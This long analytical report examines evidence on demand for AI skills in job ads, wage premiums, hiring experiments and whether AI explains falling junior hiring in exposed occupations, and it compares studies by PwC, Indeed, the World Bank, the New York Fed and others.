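AI has also begun to appear in the titles of ads for non-technical jobs. For five European countries and the United States, Indeed Hiring Lab picked out those jobs that had at least five ads with AI in the title in the first quarter of 2026 and none in the first quarter of 2023. One German ad was for an HR manager who could use "AI in HR to increase efficiency". Five ads is a very low threshold, so these examples show that demand has spread to new occupations, but not that it is large there.

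### PwC's count of AI specialist jobs

PwC reports much faster growth. From 2024 to 2025, its count of ads for AI specialist jobs rose by 68.9%, while all ads rose by 8.6%. The AI share of ads therefore grew by about 56% (1.689 ÷ 1.086 = 1.56). Since 2012, the number of AI ads has multiplied by 10.7 and the number of other ads by 2.5.

PwC sells advice on AI and uses its barometer to urge business leaders to invest in AI agents, so it has an interest in showing that AI is spreading quickly and that companies gain from it. But it publishes enough of its method for readers to understand what its numbers mean.

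PwC counts any ad that lists at least one skill from Lightcast's catalog of AI skills as an "AI specialist job." PwC includes prompt engineering among those skills, so the category is broader than its name suggests. An ad for a marketing manager who can write good prompts would count, as well as one for a machine learning engineer.

PwC collected more than a billion ads from 27 countries, but its 68.9% growth figure covers only the countries with data since 2012. Another chart in the barometer is limited to Canada, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States for the same reason, and PwC says US ads make up about 73% of that chart's total. The 68.9% increase therefore mostly reflects US ads. The full collection includes only one African country, South Africa, which supplies fewer than 4 million ads. PwC's data can't confirm that demand for AI skills is rising across the poorer economies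 in the IMF's sample of 110.

The AI share rose in every sector that PwC analyzed, though from very different levels. In 2025 it reached 11.4% in technology, media and telecoms, and 5.6% in professional services. In health it was 0.9%, up from 0.7% the year before.

### Why the counts differ so widely

A reader could find AI shares anywhere from under 1% to over 11% and wonder which is right. Mostly they answer different questions.

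| Source | Ads | What counts | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaumotte and colleagues | US, first half of 2025 | New skills for using or building AI | Almost 5% |
| Indeed Hiring Lab | Australia, end of 2025 | Any mention of AI | 5.8% |
| Indeed Hiring Lab | Six economies, end of 2024, advanced digital jobs | Using AI | Almost 11% |
| Indeed Hiring Lab | Six economies, end of 2024, intermediate digital jobs | Using AI | Nearly 2% |
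| PwC | Technology, media and telecoms, 2025 | At least one skill on Lightcast's AI list | 11.4% |
| PwC | Health, 2025 | At least one skill on Lightcast's AI list | 0.9% |

Much of the range comes from differences in which ads are counted. The share of ads asking for AI skills will be many times higher among technology companies than across the whole economy, however AI skills are defined. Timing also matters, because when the share doubles in a year, as it did in Australia, two equally good counts taken a year apart will differ by a factor of two.

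Many well-known counts define AI jobs by a list of skills. O'Kane (2024) calls this a "basket-of-skills" approach and notes that Stanford University's annual AI Index and a report by the OECD and Lightcast on 14 countries use versions of it. PwC and the IMF's January note also use Lightcast's catalog. Because these sources draw partly on the same ads, their agreement that demand is rising is only partly independent evidence, and a change in how Lightcast tags skills could affect several of them at once. The Indeed data are a better check because the ADB and Indeed researchers did their own classification, using the full text of the ads.

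Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) argues that skill lists also blur together different kinds of work, so governments can't tell which workers are scarce. For CSET's *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, experts labeled a set of job ads by hand and used them to train software to recognize AI development jobs. The researchers counted project managers who contribute directly to building AI systems as part of this workforce. Their method could therefore count a project manager at an AI company whose ad lists no AI skill and leave out an accountant whose ad requires Copilot, while a skill list would do the reverse.

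These definitions suit different purposes. A government needs a count like CSET's to decide how many machine learning engineers to train, but the ADB's category for AI use would be more helpful in deciding whether every office worker should learn to use a chatbot.

### Bigger freelance projects at similar rates

Freelance platforms give researchers information that ordinary job ads lack. Clients post a project with a budget or an hourly rate, and the platform can record how long hourly work took.

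*Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study by OpenAI with the freelance platform Upwork, reports that requests for AI have spread to more types of project and that clients now group tasks into new combinations. Both companies benefit from good news about AI and freelancing, because OpenAI sells tools that freelancers use and Upwork earns money when clients hire freelancers.

According to Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026), fixed-price freelance projects involving AI had budgets about 52% higher than other projects of the same kind posted in the same month, but the hourly rates that clients offered were only 1.5% higher. Freelancers on hourly AI contracts worked about 41% more hours in the first 90 days. The price and hours data run to April 2026.

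With these differences, a freelancer who normally charges $40 an hour and works 100 hours on a contract would work 141 hours at $40.60 and earn about $5,725 instead of $4,000. Nearly all of the extra $1,725 would be pay for the extra hours. This is only an illustration, because the rates come from posted ads and the hours from contracts on which someone worked.

More hours on one contract can still be valuable, since a freelancer spends less time looking for the next client. But AI may not be the reason the projects are larger. A client with a big project lists more tasks in the description, which makes a mention of AI more likely. The researchers adjusted for the category of work, which doesn't solve this problem, and they describe their results as associations.

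Other figures from Upwork seem to conflict with this. 虎嗅网's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, reports that contracts for generative AI and creative production grew by 90% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while the average income from each fell by 13%. Total income from these contracts would then have risen by about 65% (1.90 × 0.87 = 1.65). Both sets of figures could be true. For example, if AI contracts fell from $1,000 to $870 on average while others stayed at $570, AI contracts would still pay about 53% more. A likely explanation for the fall is that AI contracts now include small, simple jobs as well as the larger ones that specialists used to do.

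Rising demand for AI skills has not made freelance work easier to find. 虎嗅网 reports that entry-level projects on Upwork fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026, compared with 19.1% for the market as a whole. Nearly half of the IT projects involving AI asked for expert-level experience. Beginners who learn to use AI may therefore still be shut out of the growing part of the market.

Upwork says in *In-Demand Skills 2026* that most of the ten most-demanded skills in each category have stayed the same, and that AI image and video tools have not reduced demand for editing and illustration. But a ranking can't show whether a market is shrinking, because the top ten would stay the same if every kind of project fell by a fifth. PYMNTS's *Upwork Navigates Cross-Currents as AI Reshapes Freelance Demand* reports that Upwork cut its 2026 revenue forecast from $760–790 million to $730–750 million, partly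 because it expected more automation by AI. Fewer referrals from Google search also hurt the company.

The freelance data therefore resemble the IMF's headline results, with more demand for AI skills in a shrinking market. They may not be a good guide to ordinary employment, because a client can replace a freelancer by not posting the next project, whereas an employer replacing an employee has to deal with contracts, notice periods and the employee's other tasks.

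### What a wage premium measures

Published estimates of the pay premium for AI skills vary even more than the counts. PwC puts the average premium at 61.9%, while Indeed Hiring Lab reports 3.6% for using AI and 6% for developing it in the six Asia-Pacific economies.

PwC calculates its premium by comparing the average pay in a sector's ads that list an AI skill with the average in those that don't. It does not adjust for occupation, education, experience or location, so the calculation is much cruder than the example PwC uses to explain it, of two lawyers, only one of whom has AI skills.

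If a retailer posted 98 ads for shop assistants at $30,000 and two for data scientists at $90,000, PwC's method would give an AI premium of 200%, even if learning AI would not raise any shop assistant's pay. This may be why PwC's premium is highest, at 118%, in consumer markets, where shops and restaurants advertise many low-paid jobs. The 62% figure mostly reflects how well AI jobs pay rather than what AI skills are worth.

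The Indeed estimates come from comparing ads with the same job title at the same firm. The researchers also held constant the province, the level of digital skills and many other requirements. The results are close to the IMF's premiums for the United States, which are not based on comparisons within firms.

That comparison matters because employers who want AI skills seem to be more generous overall. The World Economic Forum's *These 3 charts show how AI is affecting wages* (2026) cites an analysis of US ads from 2018 to 2024 in which AI jobs were about twice as likely as others to offer parental leave. AI skills don't make workers more likely to need parental leave, so a simpler explanation is that large, profitable companies offer better benefits and higher pay to everyone and also happen to hire for AI.

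Comparing ads within one firm removes this difference, but it can also remove part of what a worker gains. Someone who learns AI and moves from a small accounting office to a bank may earn 20% more. If the bank pays all its accountants that much, a comparison within the bank will show no premium. The estimates could also be too low because an ad that mentions AI may count as requiring advanced digital skills instead of intermediate ones. Some of the extra pay for AI would then be included in the premium for advanced skills, which is 26%, compared with 11% for intermediate skills.

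The 3.6% figure may also be too high, because an ad's salary reflects all the qualities the employer hopes to attract. A bank might advertise two jobs for data analysts, one of them in a new team that is automating its reports. It may offer more money for that job to attract someone experienced and quick to learn. An analyst who took a weekend course in AI would have the skill in the ad, but not necessarily those other qualities. Controlling for an ad's stated requirements helps only if the employer lists those qualities too.

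### Experiments with job applications

Economists can avoid some of these problems with a correspondence test, in which they send employers applications that differ in only one respect and count the replies. If applicants with AI training get more interview invitations than otherwise identical applicants, the training must be the reason.

In *Artificial Intelligence Capital and Employment Prospects*, Drydakis (2024) ran a hiring experiment with four real students, two men and two women, who had studied economics at the same English university. One man and one woman had taken a module on AI in business, which included machine learning, while the other two had taken a similar business module without AI. All four were 21 and White British, had the same class of degree, and listed the same skills and hobbies and no paid work experience. From August to December 2022, the research team sent a matched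 pair of applications, either the two men's or the two women's, to each of 1,338 firms with entry-level business jobs.

Firms invited 52% of the applicants with AI training to an interview, and 30% of those without it. Of the 359 firms that invited only one of the two applicants, 329 chose the one with AI training. Large firms showed a stronger preference than small ones.

Applicants with AI training also got interviews for better-paid jobs. For the women, the advertised wages were 13% higher on average, according to Anglia Ruskin University's *AI knowledge gets your foot in the door*. A comparison within one firm would miss this kind of gain, since the students reached different employers. But the figure measures advertised wages for jobs the students might have gotten, not earnings.

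The design has a serious weakness. The team sent 2,676 applications, but only two people in the experiment had AI training. The same man with AI training competed against the same man without it 680 times. If the trained man's CV was slightly better in some other way, he had that advantage all 680 times, and it was counted as an effect of AI training.

Drydakis took steps to prevent this, such as alternating the order and layout of the applications. He also asked 85 managers to rate them before the experiment, and they saw no significant difference in quality. The HR managers gave both kinds about 8.2 out of 10. These ratings are reassuring, but they make the 22-point gap more surprising. Sending both applications to the same firm may have exaggerated the gap, because a recruiter who receives two nearly identical applications from the same university, and wants to meet only one applicant,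 will choose based on whatever difference remains.

In *The Elusive Returns to AI Skills*, Firpo, Niemann and Danilov (2025) sent 1,185 résumés from fictitious applicants to UK vacancies in a range of occupations. They randomly chose which résumés listed advanced AI qualifications, a design that avoided the problem of fixed pairs. On average, the qualifications had no statistically significant effect on the number of callbacks.

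The sample is smaller, but that doesn't explain the disagreement. If half of the résumés listed AI qualifications and about 30% of the others got a callback, as in Drydakis's experiment, the standard error of the difference would be:

√(2 × 0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 592) ≈ 2.7 percentage points

An effect of 22 points would be about eight times the standard error and almost certain to be statistically significant, while an effect of 4 points would fail to reach significance about two times in three. The result is therefore hard to reconcile with a benefit as large as the one Drydakis found, but it is consistent with a modest one.

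Firpo and colleagues did find positive effects for jobs in engineering and marketing. When researchers look at many occupations, a few will usually show an effect by chance, so the marketing result deserves somewhat more weight because they had planned to test it. Their registration of the experiment, *Impact of AI Skills on Callback in Job Applications* (Danilov, Firpo and Niemann, 2021), lists a comparison of marketing with human resources and with finance and accounting, but does not list engineering. Firpo and colleagues also found stronger responses in industries less exposed to AI, perhaps because applicants with AI qualifications are rarer there, but they describe that analysis as exploratory.

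Timing may explain some of the difference between the two experiments. According to its registration, the résumé experiment's fieldwork ran from March to May 2021, more than a year before Drydakis began. The applications also differed, because Drydakis's students described their AI training in a full paragraph of the cover letter, which a recruiter would find hard to overlook, whereas Firpo and colleagues added qualifications to a résumé. Still, the weaker result is more trustworthy evidence of how a line about AI affects an applicant's chances, because it comes from random assignment.

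Neither experiment gives much evidence about the skills that most employers now ask for. ChatGPT came out only in the last weeks of Drydakis's fieldwork. Both studies tested fairly advanced training, and Drydakis's students needed good grades in mathematics, statistics and econometrics to take the AI module. A certificate in using chatbots could be worth less because it is easier to get, or more because it is useful in more jobs.

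The two experiments also can't show whether AI skills make up for being older or lacking a degree. Drydakis gave every applicant the same age and degree, and Firpo and colleagues registered their study for entry-level applicants with a business background. To find out, researchers would have to vary AI skills along with age or education. For example, they could send out CVs with and without a degree and add AI skills to a random half of each group. If applicants with AI skills but no degree got as many interviews as graduates without AI skills, the skills would have made up for the degree.

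Even a convincing effect on interviews wouldn't explain why employers respond. They may expect the applicant to do better work with AI, or they may take the module as a sign that the applicant is ambitious and keeps up with new technology. Drydakis considers both explanations, but his experiment can't separate them. The difference matters if many people take the same course, because the skwould remain useful even after most applicants had taken the module and it no longer set anyone apart as ambitious. An applicant's better chance of an interview also doesn't mean that employers will hire more people in total, since some of those invitations may come at the expense of other applicants.

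A much larger experiment could give a clearer answer for the period since ChatGPT. In *The Demand for Artificial Intelligence Ability*, Cao (2026) and colleagues in Hong Kong, the United States and Britain registered a plan to send 50,000 fictitious applications between February and August 2026, half of them listing AI skills. A sample of that size could detect a difference in callbacks of little more than one percentage point.

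## Whether AI explains the fall in hiring

Economists outside the IMF also find that hiring has fallen behind in occupations exposed to AI. They disagree about the cause, largely because of a hiring boom and slowdown that began before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Employers hired unusually fast as economies reopened after the pandemic, and hiring slowed after the US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022. White-collar and technology jobs went through both, and many of them are also exposed to AI.

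### Two readings of the same American ads

Economists at the World Bank and the New York Fed both analyzed Lightcast's US job ads and came to different conclusions.

Liu and colleagues at the World Bank studied 285 million job ads from 2018 to mid-2025. They ranked occupations by how easily employers could replace people with AI, reversing Pizzinelli and colleagues' complementarity score. After ChatGPT's release, postings in the more replaceable half fell by an average of 12% relative to the other half. The gap grew from 6% in the first year to 18% in the third.

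These figures come from a demanding comparison, between occupations with similar exposure to generative AI in the same state and industry. General secretaries and university teachers, for example, both do a lot of work that AI can help with, but secretaries are much easier to replace. With looser comparisons, Liu and colleagues found larger declines:

| Occupations compared | Average decline | First year | Second year | Third year |
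|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the whole country | 23% | 16% | 25% | 31% |
| Within the same state and industry | 18% | 12% | 20% | 25% |
| Within the same state and industry, with similar AI exposure | 12% | 6% | 14% | 18% |

In Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed economists compared occupations scoring at least 0.2 on Anthropic's exposure measure with the others. Postings in the exposed group fell behind, but the decline began before 2022 and didn't speed up after ChatGPT's release. The gap stopped growing after 2023. They concluded that AI may be contributing to the slowdown in hiring but isn't the main cause. Other cut-offs gave similar results, so the choice of 0.2 doesn't explain the disagreement with the World Bank.

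The control for AI exposure probably explains more of the difference between the two studies. When Liu and colleagues left that control out, the decline in their data also began before ChatGPT's release, so the two studies give similar results without it. With the control, the two groups of occupations followed similar trends until the release and then diverged. It is unclear whether comparing equally exposed occupations removes the effect of whatever was already reducing demand for exposed jobs.

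The method behind the World Bank estimate removes anything that affects all exposed jobs equally, such as a general correction in office hiring after the boom. It also removes part of any effect AI has on exposed jobs as a whole. If AI cut postings for secretaries by 20% and for university teachers by 10%, the method would find a decline of only about 11%. The estimate could therefore understate AI's full effect on exposed occupations.

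It could also be too high, because the two halves still differ in other ways. Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis with each of the six parts of the replacement score. The decline was clearest when they divided occupations by physical conditions, responsibility, the seriousness of errors or how routine the work is. Physical conditions partly reflect whether a worker has to be present, so the more replaceable half probably includes more jobs that people can do from home. Changes in remote work could then explain some of the gap.

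The timing also raises doubts about whether AI explains the whole decline. Postings in the more replaceable half were already about 5% lower in the first quarter of 2023. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the rapid spread of ChatGPT and to employers' ability to cut ads faster than staff. But few companies can have reorganized their work around a chatbot within four months. Some may have held back on hiring because they expected AI to take over tasks later, but some of the early decline may have had nothing to do with AI.

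To see whether chance could produce their results, Liu and colleagues split the occupations at random 400 times. About one in 15 of the random splits gave a first-year decline as large as the real one, but none matched the third-year decline. The later decline is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, but the test does not rule out another cause that mainly affected replaceable occupations.

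### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

At the IMF and World Bank annual meetings in October 2026, Singapore's president, Tharman Shanmugaratnam, warned that graduates' first jobs are "now seeing less demand". He called the evidence "already very clear", especially in the sectors most exposed to AI, as Human Resources Director's *Get ready for an AI Tsunami hitting jobs* (2026) reports.

The best-known evidence comes from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for US employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of firms with between 3.5 and 5 million employees. They ranked occupations by AI exposure and divided them into fifths. From November 2022 to June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds employed in the two most exposed fifths fell by about 11%, while it rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in exposed jobs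 was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace:

1 − 0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 19%

A year earlier the gap was 15%. There was no comparable gap for experienced workers, and total employment at these firms grew by about 6%. Gains in other jobs offset most of the young people's losses in exposed jobs, so total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 1.9%.

The employment gap kept widening even though the New York Fed found that the gap in postings had stopped growing. These findings are compatible because a lasting cut in hiring lowers employment only gradually.

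The New York Fed economists also found that postings for junior and senior roles in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel. A parallel fall can still hurt young people more, even if employers have no preference for experience. Suppose an occupation employs 100 people aged 22 to 25 and 900 older people, and employers normally hire 40 younger and 60 older people a year. If they cut both kinds of hiring by 20%, they hire 8 fewer younger people, or 8% of the younger workforce, and 12 fewer older people, or 1.3% of the older workforce.

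Brynjolfsson and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation. Young people often enter exposed jobs after college, which makes them especially dependent on hiring in their early twenties. But the researchers found a similar gap in occupations that don't require a degree, and among 18- to 21-year-olds, for whom the difference in dependence on hiring is smaller.

The World Bank's ads also suggest that employers have cut junior hiring more than senior hiring. After the first year, postings asking for up to two years' experience were down by about 19%, compared with 10% for those asking for at least six years. The two studies identified junior jobs differently. Liu and colleagues used the experience that employers asked for, which 55% of ads don't mention, while the New York Fed economists used Lightcast's own junior and senior labels. Neither approach is obviously better, so the ads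 alone don't show whether employers have turned away from beginners.

The 19% figure probably shouldn't be applied to the whole US economy either. ADP's clients in the sample are larger than the average firm and employ more people in exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked their results for 2022 to 2024 against the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 percentage points in the ADP data but only about 2 in the survey, too small to distinguish from zero. The results were similar for professional, information and financial services, where both sources showed a gap of more than 20 points, and differed mainly in education, health and public administration.

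Official records of employers and their staff do support the general pattern. Tucker's *You're (not) Hired* (2026), written for the US Census Bureau, compares industries within states. It finds that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in the most exposed fifth fell by 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. These records aren't limited to one payroll company's clients, but they show a worker's industry and not their job, so a receptionist and a programmer at the same software company count as equally exposed. Hiring also dropped immediately after the release, which raises the same doubt about timing as the World Bank results.

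### The boom, interest rates, remote work and education

After a boom, the size of a measured fall in postings depends heavily on the starting date. Suppose postings in exposed occupations, relative to other postings, rose from 100 in 2019 to 130 in early 2022, then fell to 115 just before ChatGPT's release and 95 in 2025. The fall to 2025 would be 5% measured from 2019, 27% from early 2022 and 17% from just before ChatGPT's release. Much of the two larger falls would reflect the end of the boom.

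Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured how much of the decline in young people's employment was a return to normal. Employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth from 2018–19 to mid-2020, then fell by about 30 points. The first 13 points of the fall reversed the earlier rise, returning the two groups to roughly their 2018–19 relationship by November 2022. The other 17 points came later, so a return to normal can't easily explain them.

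Higher interest rates make it more expensive for companies to borrow and expand. To test whether this caused the gap between the most and least exposed fifths, the researchers controlled for earlier estimates of how strongly each occupation responds to interest rates. The gap barely changed, going from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. However, the estimates come from rate changes before 2020 and mostly capture effects on industries that make goods, so they may miss the effect of the 2022 rises on software companies and consultancies.

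Another possible explanation for technology jobs is a 2022 US tax change that stopped companies from deducting software development costs immediately, which may have discouraged them from hiring programmers. But the gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out computer occupations, and it is only slightly smaller when they leave out technology firms.

Remote work is harder to rule out. Companies whose staff work from home may find it difficult to train beginners, or may move some jobs abroad. In *Generative AI and Posted Labor Demand*, Cerina, Nobili and Rosso (2026) found that junior postings in exposed occupations had fallen considerably more than senior ones. But the difference opened in 2021–22, before ChatGPT was released, and disappeared once they controlled for how suitable each job had been for remote work. Using payroll data, however, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that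 controlling for remote work reduced their gap only from 17.9 to 15.2 points.

These two results may both be correct, since one describes ads and the other employment. The effects of AI and remote work are hard to separate because the jobs people can do from home are often the jobs AI can help with, as both involve working on a computer. If nearly all exposed jobs can be done remotely, there are few others to compare them with. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did find slower employment growth for young people in exposed jobs that can't be done remotely, such as bank teller and receptionist, so remote work is unlikely to be the only cause.

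Education had the largest effect on the estimate. Controlling for the share of college graduates in each occupation halved the gap, to 9.1 points. Adding controls for interest rates and remote work reduced it to 8.0 points, and it was no longer statistically significant. Graduates who studied during the pandemic may have learned less, making employers reluctant to hire them. Or AI may be particularly good at what people learn in college, in which case the education control removes part of AI's effect along with everything else that affects graduates. The data aren't enough to distinguish these explanations, so either could account for the half of the gap that disappears.

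The payroll study's strongest evidence for AI as a cause is that young people's employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI, but not in those where they mostly work with it. The distinction comes from Anthropic's classification of conversations with its Claude models. Higher interest rates wouldn't produce this difference in employment unless they happened to hit the same occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still describe their results as early indicators rather than estimates of what AI caused.

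### Fewer people leaving

Part of the fall in hiring may come from fewer workers quitting, which leaves employers with fewer positions to fill. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that both hiring and departures have fallen since 2022, in exposed and less exposed jobs alike. Among young workers, departures fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed ones, so layoffs don't explain the gap between the two groups.

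In France, too, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, in *Generative AI*, written for the Banque de France, the French central bank. The difference is about 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*. But fewer contracts are ending too, and total employment at firms that report using AI intensively does not differ significantly from that at other firms.

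A survey of French companies gives some reason to doubt that AI explains the whole fall in hiring. In *L'IA s'installe dans les entreprises françaises*, Genre and Parpais (2026) describe the survey, which covered about 7,000 firms in early 2026. Two thirds of those with at least 20 employees used generative AI, but mostly in a limited or experimental way, and only 31% of those users had noticed a gain in productivity. Companies that are still experimenting seem unlikely to have cut junior hiring sharply because AI already does the work. But they could be hiring less in anticipation, and the surveyed firms do expect AI to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years.

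Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports that junior hiring in French office jobs fell 28% and that jobs people can do remotely are also easier to automate. The effects of remote work and AI on hiring are therefore as hard to separate in France as in the United States.

### Firms that adopted AI

Comparing occupations can't show whether the firms that hire less are the ones using AI, so several economists have compared firms that adopted AI with firms that did not.

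In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) used online résumés to follow about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 US firms. They counted a firm as an adopter once it advertised for someone to integrate generative AI into its work. Junior employment at adopters then fell sharply relative to other firms, while senior employment hardly changed. Hosseini and Lichtinger attribute the fall to slower hiring rather than layoffs or promotions. But a firm looking for an AI integrator may also be reorganizing in other ways, and it might have hired fewer juniors even without AI.

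A natural experiment with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot comes closer to showing cause. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, studied 5,414 multinational firms that employ 38% of US programmers. Early adopters were already hiring more than other firms before Copilot's launch, so simply comparing the two groups would mislead. The economists instead relied on the timing of software purchase reviews, which large companies schedule in advance. A firm whose review happened to fall soon after the launch had a reason to adopt Copilot early that was unrelated to its hiring plans.

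Raymond and Dillon found that firms that adopted Copilot because of a review hired 29% fewer technical workers per quarter one year later. The drop in hiring was concentrated in junior roles that consist largely of coding, and firms shifted toward experienced workers and jobs that combine coding with design. They found no effect on departures or the total number of technical staff.

Total employment should fall eventually, but the change may at first be too small to detect. Suppose a firm has 1,000 technical workers and normally hires 40 a quarter to replace those who leave. A 29% cut in hiring means about 12 fewer hires that quarter, or 1.2% of its technical staff. A study of employment could easily miss that in the first few quarters, but the cut would be obvious to graduates applying for the jobs.

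This is the best evidence so far that AI has reduced some kinds of hiring, but it is limited to technical jobs at multinational companies and to one product. It can't show the effect on the whole market, because other firms might hire the programmers these companies didn't hire.

Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, took a broader view, with 1.25 billion job postings and 154 million employment records from 41 countries. They identified adopters from ads for jobs that involve using generative AI. In their model, adoption changes a firm's demand for workers in two ways. If AI makes the firm more productive, it can sell more and needs more workers of every kind. AI also changes which tasks each kind of worker does, which can raise demand for some and lower it for others. In simplified form:

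change in demand for a group = productivity effect for the whole firm + effect of changes in that group's tasks

Suppose a firm adopts AI and its senior staff grows by 6% while its junior staff stays the same size. The productivity effect is the same for both groups, so the 6-point difference must come from changes in their tasks. If productivity gains raised demand for both groups by 2%, those changes must have raised demand for seniors by 4% and lowered it for juniors by 2%. AI would then have taken over some junior work even though the firm employed as many juniors as before.

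To estimate the effect of AI adoption, Chandar and Klein Teeselink compared foreign subsidiaries of companies that adopted AI with similar subsidiaries of other companies. They used foreign subsidiaries because a decision at headquarters is less likely to reflect conditions in a subsidiary's local job market. Juniors became a smaller share of the workforce, mainly because the number of senior workers grew. Senior workers also shifted toward occupations exposed to AI. The economists found signs of modest gains in productivity and total employment, but they call this evidence only suggestive.

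The gains therefore went mostly to experienced people. This result is more hopeful than the one for Copilot, but the two are compatible because Raymond and Dillon studied new technical hires, while Chandar and Klein Teeselink studied everyone employed. The subsidiary comparison has its own weakness, because a company that adopts AI may be reorganizing worldwide at the same time. Neither result supports the idea that AI has reduced demand for workers of all ages.

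More capable AI could change this. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) estimates how exposed US public companies are to AI agents by checking whether their share prices move with weekly agent use. Companies one standard deviation more exposed had 2.1% lower growth in postings over the next six months and 3.2% lower growth over nine. After the release of Claude Code 2.0, a coding agent, the six-month figure was 4.7%. The decline was concentrated in jobs below senior level. Exposure to AI use in general had no significant relationship with postings once the study accounted for agents.

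If this is right, a gap in postings that stopped growing while companies used chatbots could start growing again as companies adopt agents. But share prices reflect what investors expect rather than what a company does. A software firm's shares may move with agent use because investors think agents threaten its products, and the firm might then hire less because its sales are weak.

### Richer and poorer countries

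Most of this evidence comes from the United States, while most of the 110 economies in the IMF's study are poorer than the United States. *Who Takes the Hit?* (2026), an ASEAN+3 Macroeconomic Research Office (AMRO) seminar paper by Shu Yu of the World Bank and Xianguo Huang of AMRO, covers 84 countries and 555 million Lightcast ads from 2021 to mid-2025. Like the World Bank's US study, it compares occupations that have similar exposure to generative AI but differ in how replaceable they are. It also controls for how sensitive occupations are to monetary policy.

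In high-income countries, postings in more replaceable occupations fell by an average of 5.8% relative to the others, and the effect grew over time. In middle- and low-income countries it was much smaller and not statistically significant. Among countries with similar incomes, the decline was larger where more people used generative AI, spoke English well or had more schooling, and where the economy specialized in digital services trade.

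This pattern fits the AI explanation fairly well, because a technology should have less effect where fewer people use it. It is not decisive, since rich countries with large digital industries may also have had the biggest booms in office hiring. The data start in 2021, too late to show what was normal before the pandemic. Some of the difference may also come from which employers advertise online in each country. *Generative AI and Firm Hiring Demand* (2026), from researchers at Georgia State University, could help with this because its data allow comparisons of the same company's hiring in different countries. It uses 77.8 million postings from 186 countries, covering more than 37,000 firm-country pairs.

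Richer countries could therefore account for most of the fall in hiring that the IMF's study found in exposed occupations.

### Whether demand for AI skills makes up for lost openings

The rise in ads for AI skills can't be counted against the fall in hiring in the same occupation, because the total number of postings already includes the ads that ask for AI skills. If postings for programmers fall by 10%, that is the decline after counting every ad for a programmer who can use AI. Demand for AI skills within an occupation changes who can apply for the remaining jobs, and only openings in other occupations could make up for the loss.

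Total demand for workers might still hold up. Georgia CEO's *New Data Challenges AI Job Loss Narrative* (2026) reports on an analysis by the University of Maryland and LinkUp, a job data company, of 155 million US postings since 2018. The researchers found no evidence that AI is reducing overall demand for labor, and suggested that it may be creating more opportunities for new graduates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues likewise see no widespread job losses. But overall demand also depends on consumer spending, interest rates and much else, so steady demand doesn't show that AI jobs replaced the lost openings. In the Maryland data, AI jobs started at 0.28% of postings, so even very fast growth adds few openings at first.

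The new openings may also go to different people. Raymond and Dillon found that firms with Copilot shifted toward experienced workers, and Chandar and Klein Teeselink found that senior staff accounted for most of the growth at adopting firms. An ad for a senior engineer who can manage AI agents doesn't help a graduate who would have applied for a junior coding job. If companies keep hiring fewer beginners, they may have fewer experienced people to choose from in ten years.

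According to Business Today (2026), a World Bank report found that job ads in rich countries were over five times as likely to list AI skills as ads in middle-income countries in the first half of 2025. Middle-income countries have so far lost few openings to AI, so they have fewer to replace. If AI use there catches up, hiring in their call centers and back offices could fall before employers advertise many jobs that need AI skills.

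## Reskilling and digital education: the recommendations and their evidence

This report lacks details of the advice on reskilling and digital education in the IMF study of 110 economies, including which workers should be trained and who would pay. Jaumotte and colleagues made fuller recommendations in the January note. These are a useful guide to how IMF economists think about training, but the October study's recommendations may go further or differ.

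Job ads can show that employers ask for AI skills more often and post fewer openings in exposed occupations. Anyone who concludes from this that governments should pay for training also has to assume, without evidence from the ads, that courses can teach what employers want and that employers will hire the people who take them.

The pay offered in the ads also supports some kinds of training much better than others. For an American who earns $50,000 a year, the 2% premium for using AI would be worth $1,000 a year if the worker received all of it, which would soon cover the cost of a short course. The 8% premium for building AI would be worth $4,000. But if learning to build AI means two years without pay, the worker gives up $100,000 and needs 25 years to earn it back, even if tuition is free. A 19-year-old choosing a degree gives up much less pay and has longer to benefit.

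### Different advice for different countries

Jaumotte and colleagues recommend prioritizing reskilling in some countries but not others, depending on how each country's demand for new skills compares with its supply. They measure this with a Skill Imbalance Index.

To project demand, they combined Lightcast's ads with employment statistics from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labor. Countries with many professional, technical and managerial jobs come out high. For supply, they used online worker profiles to see which kinds of people have new skills, along with education statistics. Their exact formulas may differ, but projections of this kind work roughly like this:

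projected demand = sum over occupations (share of national employment × share of the occupation's ads that ask for a new skill)

projected supply = sum over fields of study (share of recent graduates × share of people from that field who have a new skill)

Suppose 15% of ads for professional, technical and managerial jobs ask for a new skill, compared with 4% of other ads. Projected demand is then 9.5% in a country with half its employment in those jobs and about 7% in a country with a quarter. Suppose also that 40% of science and technology graduates have a new skill, compared with 20% of other graduates. If science and technology graduates are 15% of all graduates in the first country and 30% in the second, projected supply is 23% in the first and 26% in the second.

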